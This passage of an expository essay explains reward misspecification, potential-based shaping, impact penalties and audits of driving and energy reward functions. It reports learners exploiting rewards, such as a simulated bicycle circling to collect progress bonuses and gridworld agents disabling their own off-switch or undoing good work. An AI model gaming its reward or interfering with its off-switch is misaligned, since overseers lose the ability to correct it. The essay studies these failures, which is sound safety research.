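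- For every level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

If the compactness condition holds and the missing attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low. This holds for every incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it counts, and for every method of optimising it. Without compactness, the result is not guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that one can then construct an incomplete proxy, and a path for the robot, along which the person's utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

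Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero, if utility and resource use are each the sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and if the resources needed for another unit of an attribute never drop below some positive amount.

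One example is a system that recommends content. Its attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement at some expense, so the proxy contains those two. In the simulation, utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

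Suppose all four attributes start at 4, for a utility of 16. The squares add up to 64, which leaves some resources unused, so the system can raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each without lowering the other two. Utility is then 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. The proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, where utility is 14.1. An engineer who tested the system only during the first phase would have seen the proxy and the true objective rise together.

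In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because, with a sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero leaves less room for the others, not more. The theorem's unlimited losses require that further damage to one thing always makes further gains in another possible. Many systems don't meet this condition, including the shuttle, which cannot make its passengers infinitely uncomfortable and whose motor has a maximum force.

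The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete. Omitting an attribute does no harm while it improves along with one that the reward includes, as carbon emissions did with the electricity bill at Rockhampton. The theorem does not cover a robot that stops early, because it describes the limit of optimisation and does not establish when the losses begin.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two further exceptions. If the robot can keep every missing attribute unchanged, each gain in a suitably built proxy is an equal gain in utility. If the person can revise the proxy along the way, a loss is no longer guaranteed, but guaranteeing a gain requires the further assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers one attribute only in order to raise another. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny improvement in the proxy, and the only safe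 response would be to switch it off at once.

If the robot is efficient, the person should put the currently most sensitive attributes in the proxy and update the list as the world changes. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). Once revenue and engagement reach 5.8 while the others stay at 4, diversity and well-being are more sensitive (0.125 against 0.086) and should replace revenue and engagement in the proxy. Utility is sure to improve as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. If the attributes missing from the proxy are also held fixed, the revisions lead to the best outcome, assuming further that utility is concave and the constraint convex.

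This is encouraging, but the person in the model knows all L attributes and how much each matters at any moment. Her only difficulty is conveying them to the robot. Designers often haven't noticed their hidden assumptions, and however often they revise the reward function, they won't add an attribute that nobody thinks to check.

### A term that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some added terms cannot distort anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified them while studying reward shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the system moves from state s to state s′, add

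F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the best, whatever Φ is.

The reason is that the added terms cancel. Over a whole run they contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) at the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) at the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the run began and not on what the system did. In terms of the stand-in condition, a potential-based term is the same constant for every policy, so it stands in for no objective. It therefore preserves the full ranking of policies as well as the best policy, which matters because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

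Suppose the shuttle is 2 km from the station and moves 1 km per step, its potential is minus its remaining distance, and γ = 0.9. Driving straight there earns shaping rewards of 1.1 and then 1, for a discounted total of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If it drives 1 km forward, 1 km back and then all the way in, it earns 1.1, −0.8, 1.1 and 1, which also total 2 after discounting, so the detour earns no extra shaping reward.

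Rewards for progress can go badly wrong when they are not derived from a potential. In a well-known experiment with a simulated bicycle, the learner received a bonus for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus each time round. Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of shaping to rewards of this kind.

They also prove that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, adding a potential-based term is the only change that is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Any other change can make the learner choose a worse policy in some environment. The battery-level penalty is unsafe in this sense, even if it matters little at Rockhampton, because its total depends on how the controller uses the battery.

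The theorem holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return and if states that end an episode have a potential of zero. If the shuttle received a potential of 5 on arrival, for example, that 5 would not cancel, and arriving would be worth more than the designer intended.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, considers learners that keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. He proves that adding potential-based shaping produces the same updates throughout learning as leaving the reward alone and starting those estimates at values given by the potential. A designer who shapes the reward this way is giving the learner a first guess about which states are promising. A poor guess slows learning but doesn't change the goal.

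### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

A designer can add any potential without changing the best policy, so nobody can tell from watching that policy whether she added one. This is a problem for auditors who have a trained system but not its reward function, and for methods that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how ambiguous the reward remains under different kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data.

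Many reward functions can have the same optimal policies in a known environment. A designer can construct one by assigning any number Ψ(s) to each state s, to serve as its value, and then choosing rewards that meet two conditions. For each action that is optimal in s under the original reward, the expected reward plus the expected discounted Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must be less than Ψ(s). Every reward built this way has the same optimal policies as the original, and every reward with those optimal policies can be built this way. Potential-based terms account for only a small part of this family.

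An expert's behaviour reveals more about the reward if the expert sometimes makes mistakes, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones according to a known formula. The frequency of each mistake then shows how much worse it is than the best action. Skalse and colleagues prove that such data determine the reward up to potential-based terms and one other kind of change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of the same action without changing the average. Similarly, a judge who compares pairs of behaviours without ever erring reveals only their order. If the judge's errors follow the formula, the comparisons also show how far apart the behaviours are.

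One candidate reward for the shuttle deducts 2 for each unit of effort, and another deducts 1 for each kilowatt-hour and 2 for each unit of discomfort. On the old road with passengers aboard, the two give every policy the same score. An observer therefore cannot tell them apart from any number of daytime recordings, but could from a single night of empty runs. In general, an observer can detect a shared penalty only in conditions where it no longer matches the objectives it replaces.

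The remaining ambiguity matters when a learned reward is used in a new setting. Suppose a turn is equally likely to lead to a dry road or an icy one. A reward of −1 in either case has the same average as a reward of 0 on the dry road and −2 on the icy one. If the road is instead icy 90% of the time, the averages become −1 and −1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whatever average rewards one picks for the states and actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function will produce them in the new setting while fitting everything observed in the old one. This particular ambiguity arises only if the reward can vary with the state an action leads to, not just with the current state and action.

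Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if the goal is only to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from, because nearly all the kinds of evidence in the study are enough for that. Error-free comparisons are not enough, because they reveal only the order of outcomes, which does not settle choices under uncertainty. Data from several environments can narrow the range of possible reward functions. The proofs also assume that the expert behaves as the learning method supposes, but real people are rarely optimal or wrong in such a regular pattern, so an observer will usually know less in practice than the theorems allow.

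### Penalties for objectives nobody listed

A few researchers have tried to turn the shared penalty into a safeguard. If designers will always forget something, they could add one general penalty for disturbing the world and hope that it covers what they forgot. This approximates the exception in which the robot holds every missing attribute fixed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such an impact penalty as

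r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state that serves for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the penalty weight. The size of the task reward is supposed to separate necessary damage from careless damage. A robot making an omelette earns enough to justify breaking the eggs, but the few seconds it saves by walking through a vase do not justify breaking the vase.

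Their measure of deviation is relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be how easily the system can get from state x to state y, equal to 1 if it is already there and smaller the longer the journey. Then

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of access to possible states of the world. Breaking a vase cuts off every state with an intact vase, and breaking a hundred vases cuts off many more. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

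Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which need not resemble the real objective. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the system could still earn under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

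where ∅ means doing nothing. An action costs more the more it changes what the system could achieve for other purposes. The hope is that goals overlap. Spilling paint on a factory floor gets in the way of most things anyone might want to do there, probably including whatever the designer forgot to mention.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In four of them, the learner could reach its goal while pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the test was whether it put the vase back afterwards. An ordinary learner avoided the bad outcome in two of the five rooms, and the full method avoided it in all five. The standard setting used 30 auxiliary rewards, all random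 numbers, but five were enough. This supports the idea that preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals also protects a particular unstated one.

The successful version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. A version without a model interfered with the off-switch at ordinary settings, because comparing a single step with doing nothing misses delayed effects.

The objection most relevant to hidden assumptions concerns the baseline. To measure disturbance, one has to decide what the undisturbed world looks like. Krakovna and colleagues showed what different answers lead to:

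- If the baseline is the starting state, the system tries to stop all change, including other people's. In a simulated sushi restaurant, learners under both penalties took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it.
- If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the system never acted, the system has a reason to undo its own good work. Having rescued a vase and collected the reward, it put the vase back on the belt to break, since in the comparison world the vase was broken.

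Turner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a baseline means assuming something about what keeps the world in good order. Designers who use the starting state assume it is the initial conditions, while those who use permanent inaction assume it is the processes already under way. Turner and colleagues propose a third option, the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. The system then receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back, and other people's reactions to its earlier actions become part of the normal course of events. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, both penalties avoided the sushi and vase failures with this baseline.

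The reply removes those two failures, but it still relies on an assumption about what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so almost anything the driving system does looks harmless by comparison, including spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but choosing it takes knowledge of the task, which the penalty was meant not to require. For the hospital shuttle, someone would have to decide whether "nothing" means parking or continuing at the current speed.

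The measure of deviation involves a similar choice. If the penalty counts only losses, a system isn't penalized for disabling its off-switch, because staying on increases what it can achieve. Turner and colleagues therefore count gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues found that this kept the system from disabling the off-switch in their tests too, but they note that it also discourages improvements. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so losing access to any one state counts as much as losing access to any other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from human feedback, which would again require people to say what matters.

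I think the way the penalty weight was chosen makes the method look better in experiments than it would in practice. Krakovna and colleagues chose their weight, β, separately for each penalty in each environment, keeping the value that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. Nobody has such a measure outside a test. Turner and colleagues describe their weight, λ, as roughly the designer's belief about how wrong her reward might be. In their gridworlds, a λ above 1 stops the learner from ever finishing its task, because finishing ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system does something useful.

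*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces this manual search with a statistical one. It adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which set a threshold from the errors observed so far. This provides a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds for a finite number of observations, which is an advance over a fixed weight. However, the guarantee covers only outcomes that someone has counted as undesirable, so it leaves out any objectives nobody listed.

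## What audits of published reward functions found

The arithmetic from the invented shuttle bus example works on any published reward function described in enough detail. Knox and colleagues applied it in 2021 to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, and published a revised version of their study in a journal in 2023. They wanted to know how many of the reward functions would fail simple tests, most of which a designer can run without training an agent.

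### Choosing and checking the papers

Thirteen of the papers come from leading robotics and machine-learning journals and conferences, and were all that Knox and colleagues could find there when they began. The other six come from respected venues that specialise in driving. All 19 appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the audit describes research from that period, not the software in today's commercial self-driving cars.

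Knox and colleagues arbitrarily picked ten "focus papers" for closer study and wrote to their authors, since nine of the ten had left out part of the problem description. The replies filled most of the gaps. For one highway controller, though, the first author did not know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted and no longer had the length of the route, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps a second and a route of 1 km.

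The audit consists of eight checks. An attribute here is any outcome that a reward measures, such as a collision or the time taken.

| Check | What counts as failing |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, with no argument that this leaves the best policy unchanged |
| 2. Preference order | People agree that one run is better than another, and the reward ranks them the other way |
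| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts a crash risk that people would not |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained policy behaves badly because doing so earns more |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward does not measure an outcome that people care about |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until training went well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a run |

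A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning. In the 2021 version, Knox and colleagues still treated missing attributes as a warning.

### Shaping and tuning

Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping, two more arguably did, and four did not. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or changing lanes. The behaviour these terms encourage usually accompanies good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian.

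Eight of the 13 were focus papers. None of the eight separated its shaping from the rest of the reward or discussed any guarantee, such as the one for potential-based terms. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car in a racing game, did notice that it missed the best line round the track partly because the reward kept it in the middle.

Counting shaped rewards takes some judgement. A reward for keeping to the right counts as shaping if drivers may use any lane, but it measures obedience to the law if they must keep right.

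The reward designers for eight focus papers told Knox and colleagues that they had all used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a controller, and changed the weights or terms until the behaviour satisfied them. A reward tuned this way may suit only the length of training the designers used, and any later comparison of algorithms with that reward favours the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms, and also when watching the car helps designers learn what they want. They knew of no research on how the practice affects rewards, but later experiments with reward designers began to study this.

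Trial and error may also explain why they found no blatant loopholes. A designer who saw her car driving in circles to collect points would have changed the reward before publishing. For subtler cases, they suggest taking a run with the bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions.

### A crash that scores higher than staying parked

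For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers (in the tenth, collisions were impossible). The run with the crash had the higher return in seven of the nine.

The reward function for CIRL, a 2018 controller by Liang and colleagues, adds one point for each km/h of speed every tenth of a second, so a car doing 60 km/h earns 600 points a second. Hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle subtracts 100. Driving half of a 1 km route at that speed earns 18,000 points. Knox and colleagues subtract 100 for a collision and 1,000 for a second spent in the opposite lane, which leaves 16,900 points, compared with zero for a parked car.

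The collision penalty equals the reward for a sixth of a second of driving. Because the lane penalty applies at every step but the collision penalty only once, a second in the wrong lane incurs ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

A completed drive earns 36,000 points, so the learner still has a reason to avoid crashing. But nearly all of what it loses in a crash is the points it could have earned in the rest of the run, so the loss shrinks as the car nears its destination.

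### The crash risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept too much danger. To measure this, Knox and colleagues add a third run, in which the car arrives safely. They then look for the indifference point, the chance of success p at which setting off has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the undiscounted return of a run. This is the break-even gamble from Bowling and colleagues' theorem, used as a measuring tool.

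In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a controller that crosses intersections. Its reward deducts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A car that never sets off reaches the 20-second limit after 100 steps. The returns are:

- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
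- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349

A car that crashes on one crossing in six earns about the same reward as a car that never moves. With a crossing of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between collisions, and how far they would travel if they were drunk and had 37 times the risk. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the drunk-driving estimate, and the strictest allows about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover police-reported collisions on all kinds of roads, the simulated car may spend its whole run in an intersection, and one of the nine rewards was written for a video game. However, the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates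 were far off.

The drunk teenager's rate is roughly one collision every 2,000 km. To hold the intersection controller to that rate, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. One objection is that a learner that still crashes often would then learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

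A longer time limit also makes risky driving score better relative to waiting. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds in scenarios where something blocks the car's view. Staying parked then loses 3 points instead of 1, and by the same formula p falls to 0.65, or fewer than two safe crossings per crash. Discounting has a smaller effect here. At the factor of 0.99 used in training, it raises the requirement in the 20-second case from 5.1 to about 6.7 safe crossings per crash.

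### Missing and redundant attributes

For the fifth check, Knox and colleagues listed eight attributes of good driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. The reward functions in all ten focus papers lacked at least one. The most common attributes were progress, time and collisions.

An audit's result depends on which penalties the auditor accepts as stand-ins for other objectives. Cai and colleagues (2019) penalise acceleration and travel time, and one could argue that the two together roughly cover fuel, and that acceleration also covers passenger comfort. An auditor who accepts both arguments should check that the shared acceleration penalty tracks both objectives. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step with any acceleration. If the car can choose how hard to accelerate, it would lose 1 point by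 reaching a given speed in ten gentle steps but only 0.2 by reaching it in two violent ones, so a term meant to encourage smoothness would favour the rougher ride.

Even an attribute that a reward function includes can hide an assumption. If progress is measured as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

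A reward function has redundant attributes when two terms cover the same objective, the reverse of a shared penalty. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Suppose the designer sets the collision penalty at 100, including 20 for repairs, and the second term subtracts another 20 for the same repairs. The total penalty for a crash is then 120. If she later doubles the repair weight to discourage hard braking, the total rises to 140, although she has not changed her mind about crashes. Knox and colleagues propose splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs, and counting repairs only once. They do not report how many of the published rewards had this problem.

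### The 2024 review

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. It shares at least seven rewards with the earlier audit, so it is only partly independent, but it focuses more on how designers wrote each term.

The simplest safety terms deduct the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Terms that reward speed or distance can reward a car for driving away from its destination. Nine of the papers leave out comfort. None of the rewards adapts to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. They also consistently ignore fuel efficiency and cost, so a taxi fleet that adopted one would in effect be treating energy as free.

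Abouelazm and colleagues also object that most papers add the terms together without weights, which they say gives safety the same weight as progress. That is true only if the terms are of similar size. In the intersection reward, which is also an unweighted sum, a collision counts ten times as much as a success. An auditor therefore has to compare the sizes of the rewards and penalties even when the formula has no explicit weights.

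"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports finding no method for validating a reward function other than its eight checks, which it describes as hard to apply by hand. For example, it calls the check for loopholes impractical to do manually in a domain as complex as driving. That criticism is fair, since the auditor has to think of the bad behaviour first. Calculating the indifference point takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but it covers only the runs the auditor chose to compare. The paper suggests starting from software that generates dangerous traffic situations automatically. Such software tests the trained car, so someone would still have to work out whether a failure came from the reward or from the training.

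### Ending the run early

Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. The car loses more points the longer it waits, and eventually it would lose fewer points by crashing into the obstacle than by waiting.

If each step carries a penalty of c, N steps remain and ending the run carries a penalty of K, then ending it immediately scores better whenever K is less than c × N. In the intersection reward, the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 1,000 steps of waiting, or 200 seconds. The limits of 20 and 60 seconds prevent a collision from scoring better than waiting, but removing them might make it do so. Discounting would then prevent the problem, because at a factor of 0.99 the penalty for even an endless wait totals only 1 point.

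The same can happen in a power grid. Suppose a controller loses 1 point for every five minutes that a line is overloaded, and a blackout carries a 100-point penalty and ends the day's run. A full day has 288 five-minute steps, so a controller that can't clear the overload loses 288 points by carrying on but only 100 by blacking out the grid at once. To prevent this, the blackout penalty has to exceed the most the controller could lose by continuing. The designers of the Avignon building avoided the same problem by adding a point for every hour of operation.

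A city-driving reward published by Wang and colleagues in 2020 has a stronger form of this problem. It deducts 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time. A car that crashes straight away would lose 50 points, but by Knox and colleagues' figures, one that stands still while its desired speed is 60 km/h loses about 10 points a second, or 3,711 points by the end of a six-minute run.

However, Knox and colleagues keep the desired speed fixed, while in the published design the learner sets it with "speed up" and "speed down" actions. If the learner can bring it close to zero, standing still on an empty road earns 6.5 points a second, because the reward also includes points for distance from other vehicles. The total is then about 2,290 points, compared with 550 for completing a 1 km drive. This changes their qualitative results, which they expected to hold under different assumptions.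 The reward would now rank staying parked above crashing, as it should, but also above arriving.

### Energy rewards

The same questions apply to energy systems. The three rewards below, all from 2026, are only examples, so they cannot show how common any fault is.

Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, trained a controller for 25 workplace charging points, where cars can also send energy back to the grid. With the weights from their worked examples, the reward for each 15-minute step is

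r = −50 × (kWh discharged) − 5 × (kg of carbon dioxide) − 50 × (shortfall in satisfaction below 0.8)

Satisfaction is the average share of the requested energy that drivers receive. Ou and colleagues say the discharge weight is large because using the battery wears it out and because discharging may cancel the emissions saved by careful charging. In one passage, they also apply the discharge term to solar power that the site does not use.

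This penalty is shared by objectives that can conflict. If a car discharges when grid power is dirty and recharges from spare solar power, the battery wears but emissions fall. The penalty is the same as for a discharge that doesn't reduce emissions. At these weights, one discharged kilowatt-hour counts as much as 10 kg of carbon dioxide. Even if it replaced grid power at 0.7 kg per kilowatt-hour, it would gain 3.5 points for lower emissions and lose 50 to the penalty. Lower emissions can therefore never offset the penalty for sending energy back to the grid, although the site has the equipment to do so.

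Ou and colleagues gave satisfaction the same weight as discharge to keep the two penalties on the same scale. But the discharge weight multiplies kilowatt-hours and the satisfaction weight multiplies a fraction, so the penalty for a step in which drivers receive no energy is 40 points, less than the penalty for discharging a single kilowatt-hour. If the only car leaving in a step wants 30 kWh and grid power emits 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour, charging the car to the 0.8 threshold takes 24 kWh and incurs an emissions penalty of 60 points. Sending it away empty incurs 40 points, if the penalty applies once. Averaging satisfaction across cars also hides failures, since four fully charged cars and one empty one average 0.8 and incur no penalty. As in the driving papers, the designers chose the weights by trying several configurations and keeping the most balanced.

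*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* weights its two cost terms equally "for simplicity", but the controller can't influence the first cost. Changing that cost's weight would shift the score of every safe action in a given step by the same amount, so the weight doesn't set a trade-off between the two costs.

The weight could still matter through the safety rule. Under the published formula, an unsafe command, such as charging a full battery, receives a penalty instead of the two cost terms, and the simulation leaves the battery idle. If every safe action in some step scored below that penalty, the unsafe command would be the best choice. The paper does not give the penalty's size, so readers cannot rule this out. The reward also has no term for battery wear.

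Pashaki, Maleki and Badiee (2026), in *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning*, study a company that pays households to use less electricity at busy times. For each kilowatt-hour a household gives up, the company gains the wholesale price minus the payment. The household's discomfort is not part of this profit. It enters through the household's own decision, which maximises

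ρ × payment − (1 − ρ) × discomfort cost

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly the household responds to money. At ρ = 0.5, it accepts any payment above its discomfort cost, and at ρ = 0.8, any payment above a quarter of that cost. Because the company can offer each household a different rate, it can buy the same reduction more cheaply from those with a high ρ. Some of these households may respond to money because they have little of it, not because they mind the discomfort less. The profit also does not account for the grid's capacity limit, which Pashaki and colleagues also include in the training reward.

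### From the formula to the trained policy

An audit can prove that one run scores higher than another, but it can't predict which policy training will find. The intersection reward's indifference point is one crash for every five safe crossings, but a safe crossing still scores 10.9 points more than a crash. A learner that discovers how to cross safely will do so, and may crash much less often than that ratio.

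A missing term doesn't prove that a controller will behave badly either. The charging reward has no term for overloading the local transformer, but Ou and colleagues report less than 7 kWh of overload in every simulated scenario. Charging cars at full power on arrival caused hundreds of kilowatt-hours of overload in some scenarios. They also report that their controller preserved user satisfaction, even though the example weights can favour sending a car away empty.

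A reader needs to know the trained policy's return as well as its crashes, emissions or blackouts to connect a reward with the behaviour it produced. Only three of the eight focus papers with shaped rewards reported return. For the other five, Knox and colleagues could not tell how much the reward contributed to collisions and how much the training did.

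## Experiments that change the reward and compare the policies

Researchers train a policy with each version of the reward, using the same simulation and algorithm, and compare the policies on outcomes such as cost, energy use or failures.

### A battery trained on several rewards

Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues compared rewards for controlling the battery of a transport hub in Lazio, Italy, in *Optimizing Battery Storage Systems in Energy Microgrids*. The hub has a large solar plant and a 10 MWh battery, which can supply the hub but cannot trade with the national grid. They used one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. They trained each controller for 515 episodes on 35 days of data from 2023 and then ran it on the rest of the year.

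One reward was financial and counted income from sales, the cost of purchases, and the savings from using the hub's own solar power. A second scored only battery usage, giving points for charging when the day's electricity prices were low and discharging when they were high. The other two added the financial and usage scores, after multiplying the usage score by 100 in one and 1,000 in the other.

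| Reward | Reported total (€) | Difference from no battery (€) |
|---|---|---|
| No battery | 5,723,786 | 0 |
| Money | 5,762,898 | +39,112 |
| Battery usage | 5,628,387 | −95,399 |
| Money + 100 × usage | 5,733,438 | +9,652 |
| Money + 1,000 × usage | 5,744,919 | +21,133 |

The paper labels these totals "earnings", but its text says that the battery-usage reward did best and that all the others did worse than having no battery. Those two claims match the totals only if the totals are net costs. In that case, the battery-usage reward saved about 1.7%, and the controller trained on a monetary reward would have done better by not using the battery.

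It seems odd that a reward made of money should lose money. Ghione and colleagues suspect that it steered the controller towards selling energy, and their charts show it hardly using the battery. I think the formula itself may explain this. The hub's purchases and its own consumption always add up to its demand, so

cost of purchases + avoided cost = demand × purchase price,

which is the same whatever the battery does. The published reward adds these two terms with the same sign. They cancel into a constant, and the only part left for the controller to influence is income from sales. Charging the battery mostly reduces that income. If the program instead entered purchases as a negative number, the avoided cost would repeat a saving that the purchase term already contains, and every kilowatt-hour bought would count twice. Neither version measures what the hub earns.

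Ghione and colleagues give two other possible reasons for the result. A controller rewarded with money may need more than 515 episodes, and the usage score is a smaller number, which may have made training more stable. They had not yet rescaled the rewards to test this. They also mention five training runs in the text but report four in the table. Their equations include a reward for earnings alone, without avoided cost, but the table has no result for it. That would have been the most useful comparison, because they judged all the other rewards by that objective.

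Adding a little of the usage score to the money reward helped, adding ten times as much helped less, and using only the usage score helped most. There may be a reason for this pattern, but each reward had only one training run, so random variation between runs could also have produced it.

### Time off the grid and energy from the grid

The Lac-Mégantic test in *AutoGrid AI* compares a learned controller with two others that have no learned reward. The first follows a fixed rule of using solar power, then the battery, then the grid. The second is a look-ahead program that is given the coming week's data in advance and minimises cost. The simulated town has 30 buildings, 2,200 solar panels and a 700 kWh battery. The learned controller's reward included penalties for being connected to the grid and for unmet demand, and tuning gave these two priority over the other terms.

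The table puts the result beside the one from Rye, the Norwegian farm whose figures for the learned controller came up earlier.

| Site and controller | Time disconnected | Demand met from the grid | Cost (CAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rye, fixed rule | 72.1% | 17.9% | |
| Rye, look-ahead | 35.1% | 32% | |
| Rye, learned | 71.43% | 30.61% | |
| Lac-Mégantic, fixed rule | 0.2% | 88.78% | 24,024 |
| Lac-Mégantic, look-ahead | 0.7% | 88.27% | 23,829 |
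| Lac-Mégantic, learned | 10.34% | 88.69% | 23,156 |

The learned controller kept Lac-Mégantic off the grid for about fifty times as long as the fixed rule did, but it barely changed the share of demand met by local energy. This can happen because a penalty for each connected hour makes it worthwhile to save local energy and use it all at once. Suppose a building needs 10 kWh in each of ten hours and has 10 kWh of its own. If it uses 1 kWh every hour, it is never off the grid. If it uses all 10 kWh in one hour, it is off the grid 10% of the time but still buys the same amount of energy. The Lac-Mégantic figures look very similar, with local energy meeting 11.31% of demand and the town disconnected 10.34% of the time.

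At Rye, the learned controller and the look-ahead program took similar shares of energy from the grid, but the learned controller spent twice as long disconnected from it. The fixed rule did slightly better than the learned controller on time disconnected, did much better on the share of energy taken from the grid, and cost less to run.

The cost column raises another problem, since nothing should beat an optimal plan that knows the future. But the look-ahead program may not have found the best plan, because its solver could spend at most 40 minutes on each week. It also had to choose exactly one of buying, selling, charging and discharging in each hour, while the learned controller could choose among seven combinations.

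These handicaps don't explain the figures well, though. The look-ahead program met a smaller share of demand from the grid than the learned controller and still paid C$673 more. The timing of purchases can't account for the difference, because the simulated tariff is cheaper only for the first 40 units a day and every controller bought far more than that. A difference in the charge left at the end of the month can't explain it either, because C$673 at the higher rate buys about 6,300 kWh, nine times what the battery holds.

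That leaves two main possibilities. The look-ahead program's cost may include energy that the grid share leaves out, such as purchases to charge the battery, or the learned controller may have served less demand. If the price was the same for both and each share is a fraction of the demand served, leaving about 3.3% of demand unserved would account for the whole gap. *AutoGrid AI* reports that the Rye controller met all demand, but only assumes this for Lac-Mégantic. Publishing the share of demand met there could settle the question.

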